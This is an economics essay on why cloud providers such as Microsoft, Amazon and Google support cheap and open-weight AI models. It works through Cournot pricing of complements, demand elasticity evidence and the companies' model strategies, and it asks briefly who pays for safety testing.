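# Why cloud providers support cheap and open AI models: the "commoditize your complement" argument and its consequences for safety

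## What does it mean to commoditize a complement, and how do clouds earn money from AI models?

"Commoditize your complement" is a business strategy. A complement is a product that people usually buy or use together with another one, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Commoditizing a product means making it interchangeable between sellers, so that competition pushes its price towards the cost of supplying it. A company that does this to its complements can expect more customers, who also have more money left to spend on what it sells.

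Writers on the software business have used the idea for more than two decades to explain why profitable companies pay for code and then give it away. Some now apply it to the large cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centers and have backed AI models that are cheap and often free to download. Javaid Sofi applied it to Microsoft in a 2026 ProMarket article, shortly after the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged companies to stay able to switch between models. Sofi argued that if models become interchangeable, their makers can no longer charge a premium, and the revenue shifts to the computing and tools around the model, which Microsoft sells.

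This raises the questions of whether the strategy or some other motive better explains what the cloud providers have done, and what the strategy implies for spending on safety. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and training it to refuse harmful requests cost money, and a developer that earns almost nothing on its model may struggle to pay for them.

### The rule and its extension

Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager who later founded a software company, wrote in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In one of Spolsky's examples, cheaper flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there, because more people fly in and need somewhere to sleep. A room in another beach town is a substitute, which travelers might buy instead if Miami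 hotels charge too much. A Miami hotel owner therefore wants cheap flights and expensive rooms elsewhere. Commoditizing a complement means pushing its price down toward the "commodity price", the lowest price that sellers can sustain, which arises when many of them offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart.

Spolsky used the argument to explain corporate spending on open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and companies buy consulting together with large software systems, so IBM gained if the software was cheap. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell the servers that browsers connect to. Spolsky admitted that Netscape's managers probably had no such plan and just went along with what their programmers wanted to do. The same doubt applies when the argument is used to explain AI companies, since a company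 can act in line with the argument without having reasoned that way.

He also gave Sun Microsystems as an example of a company that got it wrong. Sun sold computers, but it promoted Java, a programming system that let the same program run on anybody's computer. That made Sun's own machines easier to replace. The strategy works only for a company that still has something scarce to sell after the complement has become cheap.

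The essayist Gwern generalised the rule in *Laws of Tech*. Most technology products consist of layers that are all necessary, but none is enough alone. A phone, for example, needs a radio, an operating system and applications. A company can try to own every layer, which is expensive, or it can dominate one and encourage so much competition in the adjacent layers that no rival can control them. Prices in those layers then fall towards marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), and the company can collect much of what buyers save through the layer it dominates.

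Several of Gwern's examples come from AI. Google, Facebook and Nvidia, which make their money from advertising or hardware, have released many datasets and trained models, while companies that sell the use of models directly, such as OpenAI, have released less. The most relevant example is CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips and was an early funder of EleutherAI, a group that set out to reproduce OpenAI's unreleased model GPT-3. But Gwern's list also includes restaurant bookings, *Dungeons & Dragons* and illegal drug markets. The idea fits so many cases in hindsight that one more example is not a strict enough test, and it must also rule out some conduct.

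### IBM's interfaces and Microsoft's license

The best-known precedent is the personal computer. In 1980 IBM had no small computer to sell, and its chief executive gave a team about a year to produce one. The team bought most of the parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and disk drives from Tandon, and published the specifications outsiders needed to make accessories and write programs. Spolsky describes this as a plan to commoditize add-ins such as memory cards and printers, which did become cheap and plentiful. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a history of the launch, says the openness arose "as much from necessity as from calculation". The deadline was short, and an internal study had found that buying the parts through IBM's normal channels would cost more than the computer's target retail price.

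Microsoft supplied the operating system for the IBM PC. In July 1981, a few weeks before the launch, it bought the rights to an existing program from a small company, Seattle Computer Products, for $50,000 and a license back to the seller. IBM sold the program as PC-DOS but had not secured an exclusive license, so Microsoft could offer it to every other computer maker as MS-DOS. By March 1983 more than 20 close copies of the IBM PC existed. Their makers undercut one another, cheaper machines brought in more buyers, and nearly every machine needed an operating system.

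So IBM's openness ended up helping others more than IBM. In 1987 the company tried to regain control with a new range of computers. It expected rivals to license the patented features, but they stayed with the old design. By 1994 IBM had lost first place in personal computers, according to the historian's column *The IBM PC* (2012) in Communications of the ACM. People later began to speak of "Wintel" machines, after Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors. IBM had a trusted name but a design that anyone could imitate, and Microsoft had kept control of software that the copies needed and could not easily replace.

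Cloud providers rent out hardware, and Spolsky doubted that hardware sellers could commoditize software effectively. He wrote that a thin layer of code is enough to make one machine do the work of another, but programs differ in small ways that people get used to, so switching takes effort even when the replacement is free. Matt Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* argued that the strategy does work for clouds, since Amazon could sell more computing by running other companies' open-source programs, such as the search software Elasticsearch. AI models fall between these two cases. Most accept the same plain-language request, but Sofi points out that they behave differently and use different formats, so a business that changes models may have to test and rebuild part of its system. The strength of the argument about clouds therefore depends on how well models can replace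 one another.

### The layers of the AI industry

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Sellers measure and bill for inference in tokens, which are units of text that are often a word or part of one.

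*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the industry into hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Quartz (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also counts five layers, but his list starts with energy and leaves out data. The argument about complements needs only the four layers that appear in both lists.

**Chips.** Nvidia had over 90% of the market for specialised AI processors and gross margins above 70%, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025). AMD and Intel compete with it, and Google designs its own chips. Cloud providers have a strong reason to want cheaper chips too, because chips are one of their costs.

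**Cloud.** Hyperscalers are the few companies that rent out computing from very large data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Alibaba in China. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported Synergy Research Group's estimate that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of that market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. The top three together held 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Over that year, Google gained three points and Amazon lost three.

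OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best-known developers of AI models, along with Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Customers can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, only through services its developer controls or licenses. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run on their own machines. Some open-weight licenses allow almost any use, while others restrict commercial hosting.

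**Applications** are the products people use directly, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and many business tools whose makers pay for someone else's model.

The layers have always overlapped. Google operates in all four. Anthropic, a model developer, entered Synergy's list of the top ten cloud companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, with 2% of the market, and OpenAI had about 1%. The argument simplifies by treating cloud providers only as sellers of computing, when they also have money in the model business.

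### Four ways a cloud earns from a model

Suppose a customer pays $10 for some quantity of tokens, and the computing needed to produce them costs $6 at a cloud's ordinary rental rate. The other $4 is the model markup, the part of the price that exceeds the cost of the computing. The cases below differ in who gets the $4, but in all of them the cloud makes its usual profit from the $6.

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents machines from the cloud, runs its model on them and sells access to customers itself. The developer pays the cloud $6 and keeps the $4. It also pays rent for training, whether or not the model earns anything. Some of this rent is paid with money the cloud invested in the developer. Tech Monitor, reporting on a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of partnerships between clouds and AI developers, put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion and Amazon's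 in Anthropic at $8 billion as of early 2025. It said developers had to commit a large part of such investments to the investor's cloud services.

A cloud can also resell a closed model. Business customers find the model in the cloud's catalog and pay for it on their cloud bill, and the cloud and the developer divide the proceeds under a contract called a revenue share. Here the two split the $4 in the agreed proportion. The FTC found that the cloud companies held both revenue-sharing rights and equity in their partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Equity gives a cloud a second claim on the markup, through the value of its shares. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% of the company, was worth roughly $135 billion after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, according to Sofi. Microsoft would lose a good deal of money if the prices OpenAI can charge collapsed, which complicates the claim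 that Microsoft favors cheap models.

With an open-weight model, the cloud instead copies the weights onto its own machines and charges for their use by the token or by the hour. Unless the license says otherwise, it owes the developer nothing. Any other host may do the same, so competition lowers the price from $10 towards $6, and most of the markup goes to the customer as a saving. A host with a better service may keep a little of the markup, but the developer, who paid for the training, gets none. Gwern gives Stability AI, which funded and released the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a cautionary example because few customers wanted the company's own hosted service, while cheap cloud hosts and specialised competitors did well out of its models.

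Finally, a cloud can sell its own model. It then keeps the whole $10, but has to recover its training costs from the $4. The three largest American clouds all do this, as the FTC noted in its account of the partnerships. Google has Gemini, and Microsoft announced seven in-house models in June 2026. A cloud with its own model also pays less to outside developers. Alibaba combines this with the previous arrangement by releasing many of its Qwen models with open weights and renting out the computing to run them.

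Cheap models may therefore bring a cloud provider more computing business, but they reduce its income from revenue sharing, the value of its stakes in model developers and the earnings of its own models. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much more customers use models when prices fall.

### Safety work on the model and around it

How a model reaches its users also affects who can make it safe. Model-level safety means training the model to refuse certain requests, testing whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and building safeguards into its weights. The developer normally does this before release, and it costs about the same however much the model later earns. Platform-level safety is the protection a host adds around a model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, and checks on who holds an account.

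The developer of a closed model can build safeguards into the weights and, together with any cloud that resells the model, put filters around it. With an open-weight model, a cloud can filter only its own copy. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere gets only the safeguards the developer built into them, and further training can remove even those.

The other difficulty is money. In a footnote about commoditized layers in general, Gwern asks how companies that earn almost no profit will pay for the new technology that the dominant company wants from them. Gwern's example is Apple, which has had to lend heavily to its hardware suppliers so that they could develop new materials and manufacturing methods. Apple did this because it wanted better parts for its phones and could sell the phones at a premium. A cloud provider that hosts someone else's open-weight model would need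 a comparable reason to pay for testing it, such as customers who insist on tested models or a law that makes the host liable for harm.

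## When does a cheaper model raise a cloud provider's profit?

A cloud provider gains from a cheaper model only if it can then sell more computing or charge more for it. In 1838, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out how two companies set their prices when customers need both products, using the example of copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass. The same calculation works for an AI model and the computing that runs it, and changing its assumptions one at a time shows when the provider gains.

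### Two monopolists

Suppose that one developer sells the only AI model and one cloud sells the only computing that can run it. Every job needs one unit of each, so customers look only at the sum of the two prices. Call the model price m and the compute price c, both in dollars, and let the number of jobs that customers run be

Q = 100 − (m + c)

Each job costs the cloud $20 to run. The model costs nothing extra to run once the developer has trained it, so its whole price is markup. The developer chooses m to make m × Q as large as possible, and the cloud chooses c to do the same for (c − 20) × Q. If each takes the other's price as given, their best choices are

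m = (100 − c) / 2 and c = (120 − m) / 2

Both equations hold only when the model price is $26.67 and the compute price is $46.67. Customers then pay $73.33 in total and run 26.67 jobs, and each company earns $711. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) proves that two such monopolists always earn the same profit before fixed costs, even if one has much higher running costs than the other. Raising either price by a dollar loses the same number of customers, so both companies stop raising their prices at the same margin.

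Each company sets its price without considering the sales the other loses as a result, so the total price ends up higher than a single owner of both products would choose. Economists call this double marginalization. If the model becomes free, the cloud provider raises its own price to $60, but customers still pay less than the previous total of $73.33. They run 40 jobs, and the provider earns $1,600, $889 more than before. Of that gain, $711 is the profit the developer used to make, and the other $178 comes from removing the double markup.

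The cloud also benefits from a smaller cut in the model price. If the model costs m dollars, the cloud's profit is ((80 − m) / 2)², and each dollar off the model price lets the cloud raise its own price by 50 cents. Halving the model price to $13.33 would raise the cloud's profit to $1,111.

| Case | Model price | Compute price | Total price | Jobs | Cloud profit | Developer profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
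| Paid model, one cloud | $26.67 | $46.67 | $73.33 | 26.67 | $711 | $711 |
| Free model, one cloud | $0 | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 |
| Paid model, competing clouds | $40 | $20 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Free model, competing clouds | $0 | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 |
| Free model, one cloud with fixed capacity | $0 | $73.33 | $73.33 | 26.67 | $1,422 | $0 |

### Competition, capacity and the cost of the model

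The result depends heavily on the cloud being the only seller of computing. If several clouds sell the same computing and compete until the price reaches their cost of $20, a free model earns them nothing and customers keep the whole saving. If the model is the only scarce product, its developer charges $40 and earns the $1,600 that the cloud earned in the opposite case. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are somewhere in between. They compete with one another, but a customer that has built its systems on one of them cannot move cheaply.

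Open weights can make this competition worse for the clouds. A closed model may be available on only one or two of them, which gives customers a reason to choose those clouds, but an open-weight model can have many hosts. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies selling inference at the start of 2025 and 90 by the end. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. In Cournot's example, even if the compute price stayed at $60, the cloud would need at least 44% of the 40 jobs to match the $711 it earned with the paid model.

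Suppose the cloud has no competitors but cannot add machines, so it can run only the original 26.67 jobs. When the model becomes free, the cloud raises the compute price to $73.33 and earns $1,422. Customers pay the same total as before for the same number of jobs, and the cloud collects the markup that used to go to the developer. This case is realistic, since clouds reported capacity shortages in 2026. A cloud can therefore profit from cheap models for a while without any growth in use, whereas in the usual account the profit comes from cheaper complements bringing in more customers.

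The example so far leaves out the cost of the free model. If the cloud has to fund the model, doing so is worthwhile only if it costs less than the $889 gain. A cloud with a third of the market would collect only a third of that gain, or $296, even if all the clouds kept the compute price at $60. A model that cost $500 would be worth building for three such clouds together but not for any one of them alone, and each would prefer that another paid.

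Owning part of the developer also reduces the cloud's gain from a free model. At the original prices, a 27% stake, like Microsoft's in OpenAI, would add $192 to the cloud's $711 profit, so a free model would raise its profit by $697 instead of $889. A cloud that owned the whole developer could set the total price at $60 itself and would gain nothing by giving the model away.

### Lower markups and less computing

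In these examples "cheaper" means that the developer charges a lower markup, while each job needs as much computing as before. A model can also become cheaper by needing less computing per job, either because it is smaller or because engineers have found a faster way to run it. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the smallest version of its GPT-5.6 model, by about 80% and the price of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI credited greater efficiency and wrote that improvements to the low-level code running on its chips had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Customers see only the final price, so they cannot tell how much of a cut comes from efficiency and how much from a lower markup.

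For a cloud that rents out machines at a fixed hourly rate, the effect on revenue depends on why the model got cheaper. If the markup falls, any extra use adds to the cloud's revenue. If each job needs less computing, the cloud loses revenue unless customers run enough additional jobs to make up for it. With a 20% saving in computing, they have to run 25% more jobs to keep the cloud's revenue where it was. With a 90% saving, they have to run ten times as many.

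The single cloud in Cournot's example could avoid this loss by raising its hourly rate, because each hour of computing would now do ten times as much work. With a free model and a cost of $2 per job, it would charge $51 per job, sell 49 jobs and earn a profit of $2,401. But it would need only about an eighth of the machines it used before. A cloud with competitors could not raise its rate so easily, and a cloud that had just built data centers for the old level of demand would have many idle machines.

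Many people in the industry expect use to grow fast enough to prevent this, and they cite the Jevons paradox. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, recounts the argument of the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons that more efficient steam engines made coal-powered energy cheaper and so more widely used. The paradox is that people can use more of a resource in total when each task needs less of it.

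Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues show that the elasticity must be above 1 in a market where sellers charge exactly what the computing costs. Total spending is price times quantity, so if the price falls by 1%, spending grows only if quantity rises by more than 1%.

The condition is stricter if the model also carries a markup. In the earlier example, tokens sell for $10, of which $6 pays for computing and $4 is markup. If the computing needed falls to a tenth, its cost falls to 60 cents, but with the same markup the price falls only to $4.60. For the cloud provider's profit to rise, a 54% price cut would have to increase customers' use more than tenfold, which requires an elasticity of about 3. So a cloud provider has a reason to want low markups even when it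 expects most future savings to come from efficiency.

By contrast, a cut in the markup alone increases computing sales at any elasticity above zero, provided the cloud has spare machines. Clouds could therefore gain from the commoditization of models even if the Jevons paradox does not apply to AI.

### How strongly customers respond to prices

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Demirer and colleagues, who include employees of Microsoft and Amazon, compared hosts that offered the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day. Comparing different models would be misleading because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. A host whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens. Without adjusting for differences between models, the estimate was 0.55%.

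The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1. Much of the 1.1 figure reflects customers moving from one host to another, which adds nothing to total use, and OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The response of the whole market must therefore be smaller, and the researchers concluded that the paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. They did not rule out a larger effect over several years, since companies need time to decide how to use AI.

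David Lisk, a student at New York University, reached a similar figure with a different method in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), using data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed in that period, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, mid-range and budget products, whose average prices did change. The estimated elasticity was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 under a different assumption about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, so it is unclear from the data whether it is above or below 1. A group's average price can also fall because customers switch to a cheaper model within the group, even if no seller cuts a price.

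OpenAI made a larger price change in the summer of 2026, when it offered a temporary 50% discount on Luna and Terra through OpenRouter, on top of its permanent cuts. For most of the discount period, Luna cost about 90% less than at its launch and Terra 60% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reported that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 11% for Sol, the undiscounted top version. Customers therefore spent more on both discounted models than before, despite the lower prices.

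This is good evidence that customers will switch to a cheaper model, but weak evidence that they use more AI overall. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that came from OpenAI's competitors. The models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began. Their prices doubled when it ended, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount, so something besides price must have been increasing their use.

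Figures for American businesses suggest a weaker response. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. In August the top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10%. If prices and spending fall together, use is growing too slowly to make up for the lower prices. But the spending figure covers only one month, and part of the fall in the average price came from businesses choosing cheaper models.

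Token counts also don't capture all of customers' response to lower prices. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for input tokens stayed near $1 per million throughout 2025. As models of a given capability became cheaper, customers moved to better ones. More capable models often need more computing per token, so this shift may benefit a cloud provider even if the number of tokens grows slowly.

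These estimates leave it uncertain whether a cloud with a revenue share gains from a cheaper model. Suppose that, of the $10 that customers pay for tokens, the cloud earns a $2 profit on the computing and receives a fifth of the $4 markup, or 80 cents. If competition eliminates the markup, the price falls to $6 and the cloud loses its 80 cents. It then needs 40% more use to earn as much as before, which requires an elasticity of about 0.66. At Lisk's estimate of 0.78, use would grow by 49% and the cloud would earn slightly more than before. If the elasticity for the whole market were 0.3, use would grow by only 17% and the cloud would earn less.

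### Putting pressure on the developer

A cloud provider can also gain when the leading model isn't free, as long as there is a good alternative. *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) analyzes a company that is the only seller of one component, while several suppliers compete to make the other. In the basic case, the best supplier can charge only for its product's advantage over the second best, and the monopolist collects the rest of the value through its own price. The monopolist therefore profits when the second-best product improves, even if nobody buys that product.

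An open-weight model could raise a cloud provider's profit if it were almost as good as the best closed model. The closed model's developer would then have to keep its markup low, so the cloud provider could charge more for computing. This could happen even if most customers never used the open model.

This works only if customers would switch, and the older data suggest that few would. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled on average 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though their prices averaged six times those of open models. Lisk estimated that a change in one product's price affects use of a similar product about 15 times as strongly when both are open or both are closed as when one is open and the other is closed. An open model's price cut therefore mostly takes business from other open models. More recent figures from Ramp show that the most expensive models' share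 of use fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September, but part of that shift may have been to cheaper closed models.

The monopolist can also push suppliers' prices down directly, which Farrell and Katz call a squeeze. It can develop its own version of their product, sell that version below cost, or deny access to suppliers that charge too much. By this reasoning, a cloud provider's in-house model can be worth paying for even if it never leads the market, because it limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge.

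Suppliers who expect the squeeze may invest less. In one of Farrell and Katz's examples, two independent suppliers do research to improve their products. When research costs are moderate, each spends enough to have a one-in-three chance of success. If the monopolist buys one of them, it raises that supplier's chance to one in two, while the other supplier cuts back to one in four. An improvement becomes slightly more likely overall, but the extra research costs more than it is worth, and the total benefit falls by about 6%. In a harsher version, the monopolist announces its price before the suppliers set theirs and takes all of their profit, so they have no reason to do research.

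In Farrell and Katz's analysis, the monopolist usually gains by helping its suppliers and has no wish to shut them out. But it would like them to expect good profits while they are investing, and then to take those profits for itself once the work is done. It cannot easily make a binding promise not to do so.

Microsoft and Intel had this kind of conflict over the personal computer, although each needed the other. *Wintel* (Casadesus-Masanell and Yoffie, 2007) found that their interests conflicted over prices, the timing of new products and who would capture the most value. Microsoft could expect each new user to buy upgrades and other programs later, so it was willing to sell Windows cheaply. Intel made its money when it sold the chip, and took advantage of Microsoft's low price to charge more.

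Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues show that the effect of AMD, Intel's smaller competitor, on Microsoft's profit depended on how good buyers thought AMD's chips were. If buyers thought them nearly as good as Intel's, competition lowered chip prices and Microsoft gained. But Microsoft could be worse off than with Intel alone if buyers thought AMD's chips were much worse and Microsoft expected enough money from later sales. It would then price Windows very low to attract new users, and Intel would raise its price and leave the cheapest part of the market to AMD. A cloud provider is in a similar position to Microsoft, because a customer who comes for an AI model may go on to buy storage and databases for years. A weak open model might therefore do little to lower the price of the best closed model, and could even help the closed model's developer charge more.

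### If the next model is worse

Vipra and Korinek (2023) write in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a model is expensive to train but each additional use costs very little. A developer that loses its markup therefore has no money to train its next model. Gwern argues in *Laws of Tech* that poor suppliers benefit the dominant company because they cannot afford research that might threaten it. But a cloud provider also needs models good enough that customers want to run them.

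Cournot's example gives a rough idea of how much worse free models could be and still raise the cloud's profit. The 100 in the demand equation is the most, in dollars, that any customer would pay for a job. If worse models lowered that figure, the cloud would still earn more than its original $711 as long as the figure stayed above about $73.

The comparison changes if paid models keep improving. Suppose the developer uses its profits to build better models, and the most a customer would pay rises to $140, while free models stay at $100. The cloud would then earn $1,600 with either model, and it would earn more with the paid one if that model improved any further. This leaves out what developers pay the cloud for computing to train their models, income the cloud would also lose if they could no longer afford to build new ones.

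## What have Microsoft, Amazon and Google done to support open-weight models?

A cloud provider can support open-weight models by hosting those that others release, by releasing its own, by building tools that let customers swap models, or by lobbying governments not to restrict them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest American cloud providers, have done some of each. The argument about complements predicts an action if sellers of computing would gain from it and most other companies would not. Some of the three companies' actions fit the argument but make just as much sense without it, so they are weak evidence for it. A few have no bearing on it.

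### Microsoft's catalog and the MAI models

Microsoft sells access to models through Foundry, a catalog on its Azure cloud. According to Sofi, it contains more than 11,000 models from Microsoft and outside developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Such a catalog fits the argument, but any store has a reason to stock what its customers ask for. Microsoft's decision to offer DeepSeek's free models next to those of OpenAI, a company it partly owns, is stronger evidence, because if it cared mainly about the value of its stake, it would have been slower to offer customers a cheap alternative.

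Microsoft has been less open with its own models. On June 2, 2026, its AI division announced seven in-house models, called MAI, for images, speech, transcription, reasoning and programming. In the launch speech, the company named three outside hosts that would offer the models and told developers they could "tune the weights directly yourself", but it did not promise a free download (transcript in Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). The reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, went only to "select early partners" at first, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A public preview on Foundry followed in August (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, 2026).

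In November Microsoft said it would license the weights of its MAI models to companies, which may run them only on Azure (Dobler 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado 2026) describes the offer as a way for customers to adapt a model and run it in their own Azure account while the weights stay unpublished. The license gives customers some of the control they would have with open weights, and Microsoft keeps the computing business. If Microsoft published the weights, it would have to compete with every other host on the price of computing.

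If the argument is right, Microsoft should sell these models cheaply, and so far it has. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), which introduced a second set of models in November, reports that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. But the argument gives no reason to expect the Azure condition, which makes a model less interchangeable. That condition is closer to bundling, where a company requires buyers of one product to take another as well.

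Microsoft has given away the weights of some models, including its small Phi language models. Another early model remains free to download under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, although Microsoft stopped hosting it in February 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. But Microsoft did not publish the weights of MAI-1-preview, the first language model it built entirely in-house. The "commoditize your complement" argument is consistent with the free releases but does not explain why Microsoft withheld its more important models. A company that sells models for profit might also give away its minor ones to attract developers.

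### Nadella's case for interchangeable models

On June 14, Nadella published a post titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". The blog climateerinvest (2026) reposted most of it in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*. He warned that AI models could absorb the expertise of the companies that use them and "commoditize it". He was describing what models do to their customers, not what Microsoft might do to models. He proposed that each company build a "learning loop" around the models, consisting of its own tests, accumulated knowledge and an environment for further training. The company could then replace a general-purpose model and keep what the system had learned. If a few models took all the value, he wrote, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it".

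In July he added that businesses were "paying twice" for AI, first for the tokens and again by handing over the know-how in their prompts and corrections. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) called this "a bit self-serving", because Microsoft sells the kind of cloud environment and switching software he recommended. His July 23 post, "Frontier Diffusion and Control", was about cost. ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models* quotes his advice to use "the right model for each task" and to improve the tools and instructions around it.

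Sofi accepts most of this advice but objects that Nadella, in his June post, recommends the freedom to change models without mentioning the freedom to change clouds. A company that builds its learning loop on Azure connects its data and programs to Azure's storage and tools, and each connection makes it harder to move to another cloud. Britain's competition regulator found after a two-year investigation that technical barriers, fees for taking data out and software licensing all keep customers with their existing provider.

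Of all Microsoft's actions, the posts fit the argument best, because a company that wanted to commoditize its complement and protect its own product would give this advice. Microsoft's revenue also suggests a motive. Azure brought in more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, brings in $2 billion to $4 billion a year, according to one estimate cited by Sofi. In June 2026, Nadella said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that the infrastructure business was close to earning more profit in dollars than Microsoft's high-margin businesses.

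But the posts may also be a sign that the strategy isn't working. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* argues that the June warning makes most sense if models are becoming commodities more slowly than Nadella had hoped. OpenAI and Anthropic may have models that others cannot easily match, and they are building families of products around them. On this reading, Nadella is worried about competitors to Microsoft's own software as well as the price of a complement.

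Microsoft's products are also less neutral than the posts. Nadella told Stratechery that customers could put any model into Copilot, including an open-weight one they had tuned themselves. The interviewer added a note that, according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, a version that carries out longer tasks, still used Anthropic's models. Nadella also agreed that the deepest kind of customization, in which a company trains a model on its own work, was possible only with MAI models. A customer that has spent months on such training cannot easily switch to another model. So Microsoft encourages customers to treat other developers' models as interchangeable while giving them reasons to stay with its own.

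### Replacing OpenAI and Anthropic in Microsoft's own products

Microsoft has also begun to use MAI models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, explained the change on July 29, 2026, in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, writing that the new models often cut AI chip costs by 50% to 90%. In PowerPoint, the image model cut those costs by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's. The Excel model was small enough to run on older Nvidia chips. Microsoft also built a system for finding security flaws, in which a small MAI model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 gets the hardest 10%.

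His other reason was resilience. He wrote that a business had to assume any model it relied on could disappear because of a security incident, a dispute or a geopolitical change, so "every model in a product or agentic system should be substitutable". This was a realistic worry in the summer of 2026, when the US government had just blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Nolan reported that the block had led companies to consider using more than one supplier.

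According to The Decoder, the change gave Copilot customers weaker AI at the same price, and Microsoft kept the savings. In independent tests, the MAI models scored well behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2. Microsoft had mostly compared them with its rivals' smaller models. Nadella, however, wrote on July 23 that MAI models were outperforming general-purpose frontier models in many uses.

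This substitution is consistent with the complement argument but can be explained without it. In Excel and Outlook, the model is an input that Microsoft buys or builds for a product it sells, and any software company would like to pay less for its inputs. The saving also comes largely from using less computing, not from a lower markup. The in-house models may still help limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, like the squeeze that Farrell and Katz describe, but Microsoft would want that as a software seller too.

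The cloud business does gain indirectly. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was so short of computing that it had stopped renting bare AI chips to many young AI labs, so every chip that Outlook no longer needs can serve a paying Azure customer. But earlier in 2026 Microsoft had assigned more computing to its own research and applications, and it narrowly missed its target for Azure's growth. When the interviewer asked whether Microsoft's own higher-margin businesses would come first in a shortage, Nadella answered, "Yeah, and also research compute", though he later said that Azure's business customers would have the capacity they needed. A company that mainly wanted to sell computing would probably have given Azure customers more of it.

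### Amazon's catalog and its advice on cost

Amazon's equivalent of Foundry is Bedrock, part of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock offers Anthropic's closed models alongside open-weight ones from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, and in August 2025 it added two open-weight models that OpenAI had just released. Amazon launched its own main family of language models, Nova, as a closed service in December 2024, so it has supported open models mostly by hosting other developers' work.

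Amazon's executives also recommend cheaper models. Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer, said in July 2026 that customers worried about their bills were shifting from large, expensive models to open ones. He thought most problems did not need the biggest model, and said customers also wanted to know what data had gone into a model. *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026), which reports the interview, adds that Uber had used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Amazon sells computing, so it may gain if customers follow this advice, but others had seen the same shift. Vercel, which routes requests between applications and models, put the open models' share of its traffic at 29%.

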